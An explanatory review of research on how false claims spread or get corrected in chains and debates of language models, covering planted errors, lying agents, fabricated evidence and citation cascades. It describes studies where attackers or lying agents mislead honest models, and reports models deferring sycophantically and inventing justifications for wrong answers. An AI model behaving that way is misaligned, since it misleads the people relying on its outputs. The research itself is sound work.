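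Detection rates may have fallen partly because some false figures had dropped out of the text. In the reviewer's text, the reference checker found 67 per cent of the planted errors, slightly more than the share still present in Gemini's reports. If GPT-4o-mini dropped figures at a similar rate, the checker found nearly all the errors that remained, and most of those it appeared to miss were no longer there. The analyst's step provides better evidence that errors remained but went undetected, since 92 per cent of the false figures were present in Gemini's pipeline and the checker found 73 per cent in GPT-4o-mini's. The comparison is rough because the two pipelines used different models.

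The writer may drop the $71.2 billion but keep the 8.3 per cent rise that depends on it, so an error can persist after the original figure is gone. The 39 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors that disappeared altogether.

### Where to put the checks

Singh and Pawar ran the Gemini pipeline under three conditions: without checks, with a check of the final report, and with a check at each of the three handoffs. The check was a program that compared numbers with the correct ones. At a handoff, it also attached a note with the correction for the next model.

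| | No check | Final check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without a planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced by the true figure | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Consistency score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that when a check happens matters more than whether it happens. The experiment cannot show this, because the final check only flagged errors in a finished report, and nobody then corrected them. The reports in the first two columns should therefore contain the same number of errors, apart from chance variation, and they nearly do. A fair test of timing would let the final check correct the errors it finds.

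The first two columns also show how much the consistency score can vary by chance. Reports with a final check scored 0.28 higher than reports with no check, although the check altered nothing. Reports from the pipeline with checks at every handoff scored 0.23 lower than those with no check, which is a smaller difference. Singh and Pawar treat the lower score as a real disadvantage of checking. They attribute it to gaps left in 87 of 266 cases, where a model removed a false figure without supplying the true one. The gaps are a defect, but the scores do not show how much they matter.

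It is also unclear why 26.6 per cent of the errors were replaced by the true figure even without checks, since the later models had no access to the filings. Singh and Pawar do not explain this, but perhaps the researcher's text sometimes gave a figure twice and the program altered only one instance.

There is still a good argument for checking early. An analyst that receives Boeing's true costs will not compute the wrong growth rate, and the writer then has no false increase to explain. A final check would have to find each of these errors separately. The size of the advantage is unknown, and it depends on having the correct figures, as this program did.

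### Why the chances do not multiply

Singh and Pawar's product of survival chances rests on a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the present one and not on how the process got there. They took the chances from the misses of the three handoff checks, which were 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

By this calculation, 10.6 per cent of the errors should survive. The measured share was 16.2 per cent, and Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that the models had reformatted.

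They read the last and highest of these chances as evidence that an error is almost impossible to catch once it is part of a narrative. But each chance is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those that were no longer in the text. Combining their detection rates with the share of false figures still present at each step gives a different result.

| Check after the | False figures still in the text | Caught | Missed, as a share of all 346 | Missed, as a share of those still there |
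|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 335 | 261 | 25% | 22% |
| Analyst | 243 | 179 | 48% | 26% |
| Writer | 85 | 37 | 89% | 56% |

This assumes that the checks caught only figures that the researchers also counted as present. Prose is still the hardest text to check, but the last check missed a little over half of the remaining errors rather than nine in ten. Much of the apparent rise occurred because earlier checks had already caught errors, leaving fewer for the last one to catch.

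Multiplying the miss rates also requires the misses to be independent. Eighty-five errors passed the check after the researcher. The two later checks would have caught about 48 of them if the misses had been independent, but they caught five. The other 80 (23.1 per cent of all errors) passed every check, more than twice the share that the formula predicts. The final reports contained fewer than 80 false figures because some dropped out without any check flagging them.

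A likely reason the checks missed the same errors is that the same program ran them all. If it cannot match "71200" with "$71.2 billion" at one handoff, it will probably fail again at the next. Repeating the check therefore adds much less protection than it would if the misses were independent.

Of the 179 figures caught after the analyst's step, at least 174 had already been caught before it, because the later checks found only five new errors. The analyst was still writing down numbers that a note had marked as wrong. It may have ignored the notes, or it may have reported the corrections. A sentence such as "Costs were $63.1 billion, not $71.2 billion" contains the false figure and might count as survival. In Rodrigues's trip-planning experiment, 49 of 50 messages from teammates that had seen the wrong destination attributed it to another agent or source, and a search for the city's name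 would have flagged those 49. The 16.2 per cent survival rate may therefore include some figures that the report mentions only to correct.

A more detailed model can do better than a simple product. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how each model in a workflow responded to four kinds of error, then combined these responses along the connections between the models. The resulting predictions of which conditions would react most strongly to a planted error correlated with the measured order at 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. A direct estimate from the planted error to the final output reached only 0.36 to 0.58. The advantage was much smaller for predicting the size of the effect, where the average prediction error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct estimate. So it seems easier to predict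 which pipeline is vulnerable than how much error will reach the final output.

### A falling average

Jamshidi and colleagues studied errors that the models made themselves. They ran 250 chains of two models and 250 of three, covering ten topics such as vaccines, black holes and blockchain. Their design also included longer chains and chains with planted errors, but they give no results for either. The planted-error results would have been the most directly comparable with Singh and Pawar's.

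The amplification factor is the last hallucination score in a chain divided by the first, so a factor below 1 means the score fell. It was 0.84 for chains of two models, whose average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, and 0.64 for chains of three, whose average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

They also followed individual claims from one text to the next:

| What happened to the claim | First to second model | Second to third model |
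|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| False claim kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Otherwise transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Averaged over the two steps, the models corrected 35.2 per cent of claims, amplified 7.3 per cent and deleted 11.4 per cent. The base for these percentages is unclear because the table has no row for true claims that stayed true, which presumably made up most of the claims. But correction was several times as common as amplification and became more common at the second step.

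The table cannot show whether models invented support, because Jamshidi and colleagues matched each claim with the most similar one in the next text. A cause that the second model invents has no earlier claim to match, so it is missing from the table when it is first added. It affects only the average score, where its effect is mixed with all the others.

The score may also be poor at detecting the kind of error that Singh and Pawar planted. Part of it measures how closely a claim resembles a reference fact in wording and meaning, and "Boeing's costs were $71.2 billion" closely resembles the same sentence with $63.1 billion. The other part comes from a model acting as judge, which could detect the difference. But the formula gives the judge less weight when the claims in a text closely resemble the references, which is when one wrong number is easiest to overlook.

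### Which model writes last

The fixed order of the models, which shows in their average scores, is a problem for the main result. GPT-5.3's mean over all its answers, 0.417564, is exactly the mean of the first scores in the two kinds of chain:

(0.412643 + 0.422485) / 2 = 0.417564

LLaMA-3-70B's mean, 0.272413, is identical to the last score in chains of three, which leaves DeepSeek-V3 as the second model. The paper does not report the middle model's score in chains of three, but the same reasoning puts it at about 0.352. With that value, the average change per step is −0.0725, exactly as Jamshidi and colleagues report.

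LLaMA's score when it answers alone would be the most useful comparison for separating the effect of repair from the effect of changing models. The paper's single-model baseline does not seem to provide this, because its hallucination score (0.417) and factual accuracy (0.792) match those of GPT-5.3's first answers.

The last model in a pipeline can strongly affect how accurate the final answer is. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested three models in different orders on multiple-choice questions. In a simple pipeline, each model received the question and the current answer and wrote a new answer. On 127 programming problems, every chain that ended with Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99 per cent right. Chains ending with GPT-4o got 72 to 73 per cent, and those ending with Claude Sonnet got 61 to 64 per cent, regardless of which models came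 before. Pipelines would therefore seem to correct errors if one tested only chains running from Claude to Gemini, and to create them if one tested only the reverse order.

Jamshidi and colleagues did try all six orders of their models, with these results:

| Last model | Final hallucination score, two orders | Factual accuracy, same orders |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263, 0.271 | 0.772, 0.769 |
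| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286, 0.304 | 0.776, 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326, 0.338 | 0.789, 0.791 |

These runs partly separate the effect of position from the effect of the model. GPT-5.3's score improved from 0.42 in first place to about 0.33 in third. The model was the same in both positions, so having two earlier answers to work from seems to have helped. Putting LLaMA last instead of GPT-5.3 lowers the score by roughly another 0.065. On this rough estimate, a little more than half of the fall in the main experiment came from writing later in the chain, and the rest came from the change of model.

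The paper gives neither starting scores for these six orders nor the number of runs behind them, so readers cannot tell whether the chains that began with LLaMA improved. For one of these chains, the paper comments that "later rewriting increases hallucination", which is the opposite of its main finding.

The model may also have caused the loss of factual accuracy. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 were about as accurate as its first answers, while those that ended with LLaMA were about two points lower. The fall from 0.789 to 0.769 in the main experiment is therefore not good evidence that correction destroys true detail, although some claims were deleted.

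A baseline in which one model revised its own answer scored 0.371, which suggests that revision can help even when the same model does it. Jamshidi and colleagues do not name the model. They also give two scores, 0.333 and 0.352, for their document-retrieval baseline, so small differences between their methods mean little.

Barrak's other experiment is a clearer test. A planner, an executor and a critic answered in turn, passing on their answers in a fixed format. Some chains used the same model for all three roles. When GPT-4o filled every role, accuracy on standardised exam questions rose from about 60 per cent at the planner to 77 per cent at the end. On the logic and programming questions, the final accuracy was the same as the planner's. Claude and Gemini improved on their own first answers by at most about three percentage points.

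Every model in Barrak's study repaired more answers than it spoiled, as either executor or critic. Repair rates ranged from 1.3 to 10 per cent and harm rates from 0.3 to 1.9 per cent, apparently as shares of all answers. Gains were larger when stronger models followed a weak one. The chain from GPT-4o through Claude to Gemini reached 91 per cent on the exam questions, but Gemini reached 93 per cent as the planner, before any other model had helped. For these questions, using the strongest model alone would have worked about as well as using it to repair a weaker model's answer.

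### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in whether later models could compare an error with anything. Singh and Pawar's analyst received only the altered text, whereas Jamshidi and colleagues' models all had the original question, which contained no planted falsehood. Yu and colleagues directly varied a similar condition, using three Qwen models in six arrangements to answer questions that required facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when they put an error into the input that all the models shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one model received it.

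This supports the idea that clean input elsewhere in a chain limits the damage, but doesn't prove it, because an error in the shared input also reaches more models directly. Either way, a false premise in the user's question is likely to do more damage than one that starts with a single model.

Seeing the question probably also helps more with a familiar topic such as photosynthesis than with Boeing's costs. For those, a model needs the filing or a very good memory of it, so repeating the question to Singh and Pawar's analyst might have made little difference.

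The inserted errors also differed from natural ones. Singh and Pawar's program changed isolated numbers in mostly correct text, and an altered dollar amount need not sound odd. Natural errors include vague, badly supported or contradictory claims, which a later model might recognise without looking anything up. On the other hand, models with similar training may make the same natural mistakes, whereas they have no particular tendency to repeat a program's random alteration. Running both kinds of error through the same chain would show which are easier to correct.

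The remaining difference is in what the studies measure. Jamshidi and colleagues report an average over all claims, which can fall while many false claims remain. In their table, 54 per cent of claims at the first handoff stayed in the text in some form (kept, weakened, amplified or transformed), as did 45 per cent at the second. Singh and Pawar tracked particular false figures and emphasised the ones that remained, but even without any check, the number of these figures fell to 63 per cent of its starting value. That is very close to the three-model amplification factor of 0.64, although the two numbers measure different things.

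By the simplest count, false content decreased in both studies. Singh and Pawar also give good reasons to think that a remaining falsehood can become harder to trace, even if their escape probabilities exaggerate the effect. Neither result shows how much invented support the models added to the remaining falsehoods.

Singh and Pawar have published their code and results, which would be a good starting point for measuring this. Someone could run the 140 questions once with the true figures and once with the altered ones, then count the causes, events and sources that appear only in the writer's text. If the altered figures produced more of them, the false premises would be responsible for the difference. If the counts were equal, the writer would be inventing explanations just as often for true figures, and its instructions would be the more likely cause.

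## Whether models in discussion reject a false claim

A model in a discussion can revise its answer in response to an objection, unlike a model in a relay. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, this ability helped mainly when some of the models had their own grounds for doubting a false claim. When the models relied on one another for the facts, a single false report misled many groups, and further discussion made those groups more confident in it.

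### How a debate works

The most studied form of discussion between models is multi-agent debate, in which each participating model is called an agent. In a common version, three copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the question again with all three answers and their reasoning, and writes a new answer. After a few rounds, a majority vote decides the group's answer.

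The case for debate is that models that make different mistakes can correct one another. Suppose one debater says that sharks never get cancer and another mentions a documented tumour. The first may accept the counterexample even though it did not think of it alone, because recognising a good argument is often easier than finding one. An influential 2023 paper by Du and colleagues reported that debate often made models more accurate than a single model, including on factual questions, as Wu, Li and Li (2025) recount in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*

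When debate is compared with a single model, the measured improvement includes any gain from voting. If three models are each right on 80 per cent of questions and err independently, the majority will be right on about 90 per cent, even if no model reads another's answer. Later studies therefore compare debate with a vote without discussion, or with models that get the same number of attempts but don't see each other's work.

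### What debate adds to a vote

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, made both comparisons. They gave 2,400 questions to groups of three identical models and ran each group twice. In one run the models debated, and in the other each model only reconsidered its own answer. On questions with a known answer, three rounds of debate beat the first vote by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models. For the third, the gain was 0.5 points, which could be chance.

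Debate had a larger effect on agreement. All three models settled on the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debating than after reconsidering alone. When a group that began split two to one became unanimous, it adopted the majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time. After twelve rounds, nearly all the initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent of those whose members worked alone. By then, three debaters were little more useful for correcting errors than one independent voter.

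These were small models, and each group consisted of copies of the same one, so its members probably missed many of the same errors. *The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, also studied debates between copies and found that on hard tests they often did worse than a single model alone. Mixed groups have a better chance of rejecting a false claim. In Wu, Li and Li's experiments with logic puzzles, the strength of the individual models and the diversity of the group mattered most, while the order of discussion and showing confidence scores made little difference. Effective teams could overturn a wrong consensus, though pressure from the majority made this harder.

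*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou et al., 2026) compares 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35 per cent, but 60 per cent of the failed debates kept a wrong framing of the problem, compared with 8 per cent of the successful ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a debate that corrects its mistake will rarely end in failure. A more informative result is that letting the models search for information cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on questions that required facts from several documents. Increasing the group from three models to seven made no significant difference.

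### When one debater has read a falsehood

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested debates in which one, two or all three debaters received a short passage supporting a wrong answer. No debater was told to deceive the others. For comparison, three models with the same passages answered separately and voted. The experiment used Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and covered common sense, moral judgement and factual questions.

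A model working alone lost 12 to 43 percentage points of accuracy after reading a relevant false passage. Irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered its accuracy by no more than 6 points, so the false content caused the larger drop rather than the extra text.

With one misled model in the group, debate was never significantly better than voting, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. In a vote, the other two outvoted the misled model, but in a debate it had a chance to persuade them. With two or three misled models, debate did better than voting for GLM and GPT-OSS, by up to 24 points.

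Debate could help even when every debater had read the same false passage, probably because the passage did not convince them all. In debates with one misled model, that model gave the intended wrong answer in its first turn only 30 to 64 per cent of the time. When all three models have read the passage, one that resists it can argue with the others.

When a model without the passage disagreed with the misled model, it was also no more likely to switch to that model's answer than to the answer of any other peer it disagreed with. The misled model had more influence because it disagreed more often. In the common-sense test, true information spread better than false information. Giving one model a true passage produced 48 to 81 per cent of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one model a false passage did 25 to 28 per cent of the damage of giving it to all three. The gap was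 smaller on factual questions and absent for GLM.

These results suggest that models can correct one another, within limits. The models without the passage could compare the falsehood with what they had learned in training.

### One false report among five witnesses

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 short stories in which people move an object around. They divided the events of each story among five agents so that no agent could work out alone where the object ended up. The combined reports of two or three honest agents were enough to find the answer.

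In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry.

| Agent | What the agent knows |
|---|---|
| Amelia | The first move |
| Ella | The starting place and the first move |
| Hannah | The second and third moves |
| Lucas | The third move |
| Mason | The starting place and the second move |

Lucas knows that he put the turnip in the pantry, but he doesn't know whether someone moved it again later. Each agent voted privately on the turnip's final location, read the others' testimony, and voted again. The agents then held three rounds of discussion and voted after each one.

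Yan and colleagues ran every story twice with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. In the first version, everyone was honest. In the second, one of the two agents who had seen the last move gave a false account, such as Hannah's claim that the turnip had gone back to the green bottle. The other agents knew that at most one of them might be unreliable. The results below leave out the lying agent's vote and count three of the other four as a majority.

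| Outcome after the last round | Everyone honest | One false account |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the false location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No consensus | 22.5% | 42.2% |

About 85 per cent of the final gap between the two versions in the share of groups with a true majority appeared when the agents read the testimony, before any discussion. Discussion then moved each group further in the direction it was already going. In the honest version, it raised the share of groups with a true majority by 10.8 points. In the other version, it mostly turned uncertainty into agreement on the false location, raising that agreement by 15.8 points.

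The fall from 72.5 to 14.2 per cent exaggerates the agents' failure, because the false account changed what the evidence could prove. Yan and colleagues built each story so that a lie left exactly two possible explanations. In the turnip story, either Hannah was unreliable and the turnip was in the pantry, or Lucas was unreliable and it was in the bottle. Amelia, Ella and Mason could not tell which was true, so the best answer they could justify was "unknown". The rise in majorities for the false location, from 4.4 to 43.3 per cent, is a clearer sign of a problem.

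One reason for that rise is that honest evidence seemed to support the lie. Mason truthfully reported last seeing the turnip in the green bottle because he had missed a later move, and his report fitted Hannah's story. Every story had at least one honest agent in Mason's position.

Agents cited the honest witness's testimony about as often as the false testimony, but they endorsed its conclusion much less. The share of statements endorsing the false account's conclusion rose to 70.7 per cent, while the share endorsing the honest witness's fell to 25.4 per cent. By the second round, 83 per cent of the agents who had cited only the true evidence in the first round had also taken up the false evidence, compared with 38 per cent of those who had cited only the false evidence and then also took up the true evidence.

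The kind of lie mattered too. Inventing an extra move, as Hannah did, misled groups most, while passing off an old report as a recent one did the least lasting harm. The invented move may have been harder to dismiss because it explained how the object had reached the false location.

### After the liar has left

To find out whether the liar had to keep arguing, Yan and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and removed the key agent before the discussion began. The remaining four agents reached a true majority in 93 of the 120 stories when the key agent left without saying anything useful, but in only 37 when it left a false account behind.

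The honest agents kept repeating the false account themselves. In the last round, 273 of them across the 120 stories still cited it, and 197 endorsed its conclusion. When the liar stayed in the discussion, the account spread to more of the agents who had relied only on true evidence, but the final votes were similar. So most of the damage came from the original report and the honest agents who repeated it.

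This is much like a false premise in a document, which also has no one to argue for it. If a note gives the wrong closing date for Aldry Bridge, models can keep using that date without anyone defending it.

### Observers who saw nothing

Yan and colleagues also added three observers with no evidence of their own to the groups in which one agent lied. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a true majority about as often as the participants (32 runs against 31), but a false majority much less often (18 runs against 51). When the observers joined the discussion, false majorities among all the honest members fell by 90 per cent, but true majorities fell as well.

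The observers cited both accounts about as often as the participants did but rarely endorsed either. In the first round they mostly relayed what the participants had said about the testimony. In the second they went back to the testimony itself, and in the third they drew on the discussion again. Going back to the testimony may have made them cautious, but the testimony was consistent with either Hannah or Lucas lying, so they could not determine which one was. They were therefore right to move the group towards uncertainty, given the evidence they had. They would have needed new evidence, such as from checking the pantry, to move the group towards the truth.

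This helps to explain why truth spread better than falsehood in some of Becker and colleagues' tests but not in these. Their debaters could compare a false passage with what they already knew, but the agents in these tests could not have learned the location of an imaginary turnip from training. Much of the material in real pipelines is also hard to check against what a model learned in training. The agents also worked with their reasoning effort set to low or switched off, and might have noticed the two possibilities more often with more reasoning.

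### Do models defer to one another?

Models may also accept a false claim to avoid disagreeing, as they sometimes do with users. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues studied how this sycophancy spreads between agents in *Too Polite to Disagree* (2026). They were concerned that one agent would agree with a user's mistake, others would follow it, and their agreement would reinforce the mistake. They measured how often an agent endorsed a user's wrong claim, and how often it did so after privately disagreeing. The second measure is more useful, because an agent that believes the claim is not deferring to anyone when it endorses it. According to Batra and colleagues, the study found that ranking agents by reliability can change which agents the others follow.

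Kumarappan and Mujoo report in *Not Just RLHF* that pressure from other agents turned models' correct answers into wrong ones at rates of 44 to 98 per cent, depending on how the messages were framed and how strongly the other agents agreed. Models that had not yet been trained on human ratings (RLHF) showed the same pattern, and this training, which is often blamed for sycophancy, partly reduced it.

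Deference may also matter less than it appears to. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) weakened an internal pattern linked to sycophancy and let the altered models talk to one another. The models' writing still became increasingly similar, so the paper concluded that sycophancy was not the only or main cause.

A model may express agreement without changing its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of models discuss 50 questions of political and social opinion. The models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies when told to be friendly, but in only 10 to 19 per cent when told to be hostile. Yet in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first, so measuring acceptance by tone would have counted many changes of position that did not happen. These models may have had less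 reason to change their answers than models discussing a fact, because questions of opinion have no right answer.

Models also favour answers labelled as their own. When Batra and colleagues labelled another agent's answer as the model's own earlier opinion, without changing the text, the odds that the model would choose it rose by a factor of two to nearly four. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. A model that has already stated a falsehood in a debate may therefore be slow to abandon it, even if it does not defer to other agents.

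### Who receives whose messages

More connections between agents give both falsehoods and corrections more routes through a group. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) compared three arrangements of six agents over five rounds. In a ring, agents exchange messages only with their neighbours. In a fully connected group, every agent can receive messages from every other. In a scale-free network, most agents have few links and a few hubs have many. The agents were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and they answered 1,317 factual questions while an attacker introduced false claims or interfered with the checking.

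| Arrangement | Hallucination rate | Average number of agents a falsehood reached |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.091 | 2.1 |
| Fully connected | 0.126 | 4.8 |
| Scale-free | 0.139 | 5.6 |

Part of this experiment was simulated. The models wrote the answers, and the hallucination rate measures unsupported claims in those answers. But the program decided at random whether each message reached the next agent, using a probability set by a formula. The probability rose with the sender's confidence and influence in the network and fell if the two agents disagreed. When a falsehood stopped spreading, the program may have withheld it before any model could reject it.

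The "reproduction number" depends even more on the formula. It adds up the probabilities of receiving each message and averages them over the agents. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that falsehoods sustain themselves. Extra links add terms to the sum, so a densely connected group will tend to score higher regardless of how its models respond to the messages.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives the hallucination rate with no attack as 0.018 in one place and 0.006 in another. In one type of attack, the rate rises from 0.082 in the first round to 0.146 in the last, a factor of 1.78, but the paper reports an amplification of 1.28. Hubs plausibly spread falsehoods further than a ring does, but this study is weak evidence for how much further.

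### Whether supporting detail persuades the next model

An invented cause or study matters more if it makes the next model more likely to believe the false premise. Batra and colleagues tested a similar question by splitting debaters' messages into the final answer and the reasoning behind it. When Qwen3.5-9B read only the answer, its odds of switching to that answer rose by a factor of about 1.8. When it read only the reasoning, they rose by a factor of about 3.7. The reasoning often reveals the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of supporting detail, but it suggests that reasons persuade models more than bare assertions do. The experiment also didn't separate sound reasoning from false reasoning.

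Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, used evidence that was always false. They took real news articles, changed the facts, and asked models to rate their belief in the resulting claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). Some models saw the claim alone, and others also saw fabricated evidence for it. The evidence came either from an earlier method or from a new one designed to be more believable. These are the average ratings for the subtlest claims:

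| Model | Claim alone | With earlier evidence | With more believable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |

The more believable evidence moved every model's rating from disbelief to above the midpoint of the scale. The earlier evidence barely changed the ratings, and for three of the models it lowered them slightly. The more believable evidence also led models to replace a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, with a riskier one in 29 per cent of cases.

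Some of this shift is reasonable, because a model that does not know about an event should believe a claim about it more after reading credible evidence. The experiment did not include true claims with genuine evidence. If belief in those rose by the same amount, the models would be responding sensibly to evidence they could not check. But that would not protect a chain from invented evidence, because the next model cannot tell that the last one made it up.

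It is unclear how closely this resembles what happens in a chain. Wan and colleagues set out to produce persuasive evidence, while a model that adds a reason for the bridge's closure in passing may produce evidence closer to the weaker kind. But the ordinary details that Griffiths and Kalish's account predicts may be easy to believe.

Unchecked claims about a source can also persuade models. Batra and colleagues attributed the same argument to an agent described as having either a strong or a poor record on similar questions. The strong record multiplied the odds of adopting the agent's answer by 1.7 to 6.7, depending on the model. Calling the agent a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public had a smaller effect, and almost none on two of the three models. Fabricated corroboration may therefore be more effective when it describes its source as reliable than when it only gives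 the source a title.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) tested whether a forceful false argument could beat a true one. One model explained the correct answer to a question in a neutral tone, another argued for a false answer with as much conviction as it could, and a third chose between them and rated its own confidence. The study used five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and varied the length limit for both answers from 30 to 300 words.

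The judges sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. For most models, these confident mistakes were least common when the limit was 90 to 120 words. Above that, the models differed, with Mistral 7B making more of these mistakes again and Phi-4 14B still making fairly few. More detail therefore did not always help the false answer. However, both sides received the extra words, so the experiment did not test what happens when only the false answer becomes more detailed.

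The contest was also uneven because the model with the truth had to remain neutral, while its opponent could appeal to emotion and was instructed never to express doubt. The results show that style can mislead a judge, but not that falsehoods win when both sides argue equally hard.

### Support that nobody asked for

Agarwal and Khanna told a model to defend a falsehood, Yan and colleagues gave the lying model a fixed story, Jamshidi deliberately introduced false claims, and Wan and colleagues set out to fabricate evidence. These experiments show what happens when false support enters a discussion, but they show little about how often a model that is trying to help will invent such support.

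The nearest evidence comes from another test by Batra and colleagues. They took models that were about to change their answer and made them answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages, before writing any reasoning.

| Model | New answer already chosen, in debate | New answer already chosen, reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 35% |
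| Gemma-4-E4B | 49% | 13% |

In about half or more of the cases where a debater changed its answer, it would have given the new answer before writing any explanation. Its explanation therefore supported a choice it had already made, as when ChatGPT and GPT-4 defended wrong answers in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. This makes unprompted invention plausible, because a model that has accepted a false answer still has to justify it. But the explanation could also repeat the other agents' reasons or give sound new ones, and Batra and colleagues did not check which of these happened. Their transcripts could be used to count the reasons that appear in no earlier message and test whether models invent more of them when switching to a wrong answer than when switching to a right one.

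Other studies of honest debaters do not fill the gap. Becker and colleagues tracked which answers the models adopted, not the reasons they gave. They mention a digital forensics case in which an examiner's conclusion rested on an unsupported premise about how Windows records file access. Most models confirmed the conclusion, although they had enough knowledge to object. Endorsing a poorly supported claim can mislead a reader, but a model can do this without adding any new evidence.

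Pitre, Hou and colleagues found errors in using tools or evidence in 38 per cent of failed debates and 39 per cent of successful ones. These errors include ignoring a search result and relying on weak evidence, so the percentages do not measure how often models invented supporting detail.

Yan and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed much invention, because its rules prohibited it. The honest agents were told not to make up events, witnesses or private conversations, and had to link their statements to testimony already on record. They could repeat Hannah's story about the green bottle, but they were not allowed to add a neighbour who had seen it happen.

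## How one unsupported source comes to look like many

Yan and colleagues did not let their honest agents invent witnesses, but a claim can seem to gain witnesses even when nobody invents any. If five writers take a claim from one source and a sixth writer cites all five, readers of the sixth article will see five sources. A citation cascade is the growth of a belief through citations like these, which add no new evidence. Research papers are a good place to study cascades because they usually record where a claim came from, which rumours and chains of models seldom do.

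### Woozles and circular reports

Social scientists call the result the Woozle effect. In *Winnie-the-Pooh*, Pooh and Piglet track an imaginary animal, the woozle, around a clump of trees. The tracks keep multiplying because the two are walking in a circle and following their own footprints.

In a well-known case, Porter and Jick published a five-sentence letter in a medical journal in 1980, reporting that patients given narcotic painkillers in hospital rarely became addicted. Later writers cited the letter as evidence about patients who took such drugs at home, and one magazine called it a "landmark study". By 2017 it had 608 citations. The letter may well have been right about its own patients, but repeated citation could not make it evidence for the broader claim.

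In circular reporting, a claim returns to where it started and seems to have been confirmed. In 2009, someone entered a Casio watch's release year in an online encyclopedia as 1991 instead of 1989. The BBC repeated the error in 2011. Primary sources still gave 1989, but the error had become hard to remove because a normally reliable broadcaster supported it.

A cascade can begin even if everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose three scientists say in turn whether they believe a claim, and each has one private result of equal weight. The first two have results in favour and say yes. The third has a result against it, but she infers from their answers that they had results in favour, and she says yes as well because two results outweigh one. A fourth scientist hears three endorsements, although the third was based only on the first two and was given despite a contrary result. From then on, nobody's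 own result is enough to change their answer.

### Beta amyloid in muscle

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one belief through the medical literature. Many papers state that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, which damages them. Beta amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg searched the PubMed database for every English-language paper, up to October 2007, that discussed beta amyloid or its precursors in the muscle of these patients. He found 242 papers and 675 citations.

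Four papers with experimental data supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. All four supporting papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the other six came from independent laboratories. Of the 35 patients in those three papers, 28 had no affected muscle fibres. The other seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

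Yet the four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, compared with about two for each critical paper. Greenberg calls this citation bias. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so hostility to a rival laboratory does not explain the bias. One of those two reported that invading immune cells produced beta amyloid in every inflammatory muscle disease examined, which gave the protein another possible origin. Its authors never cited that result again, although they cited other papers with data 104 times when writing about beta amyloid.

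Amplification is the spread of a claim through papers that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured it with citation paths, which are chains of citations from one paper to another. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C). Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four review articles by one research group lay on 95 per cent of all paths.

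Path counts can mislead because paths multiply much faster than papers. If five papers each cite all the earlier ones, they produce 10 citations and 26 paths. Ten such papers produce 45 citations and 1,013 paths, even if all ten depend on a single experiment. The 220,553 paths therefore measure how densely the papers cited one another, not how much evidence there was.

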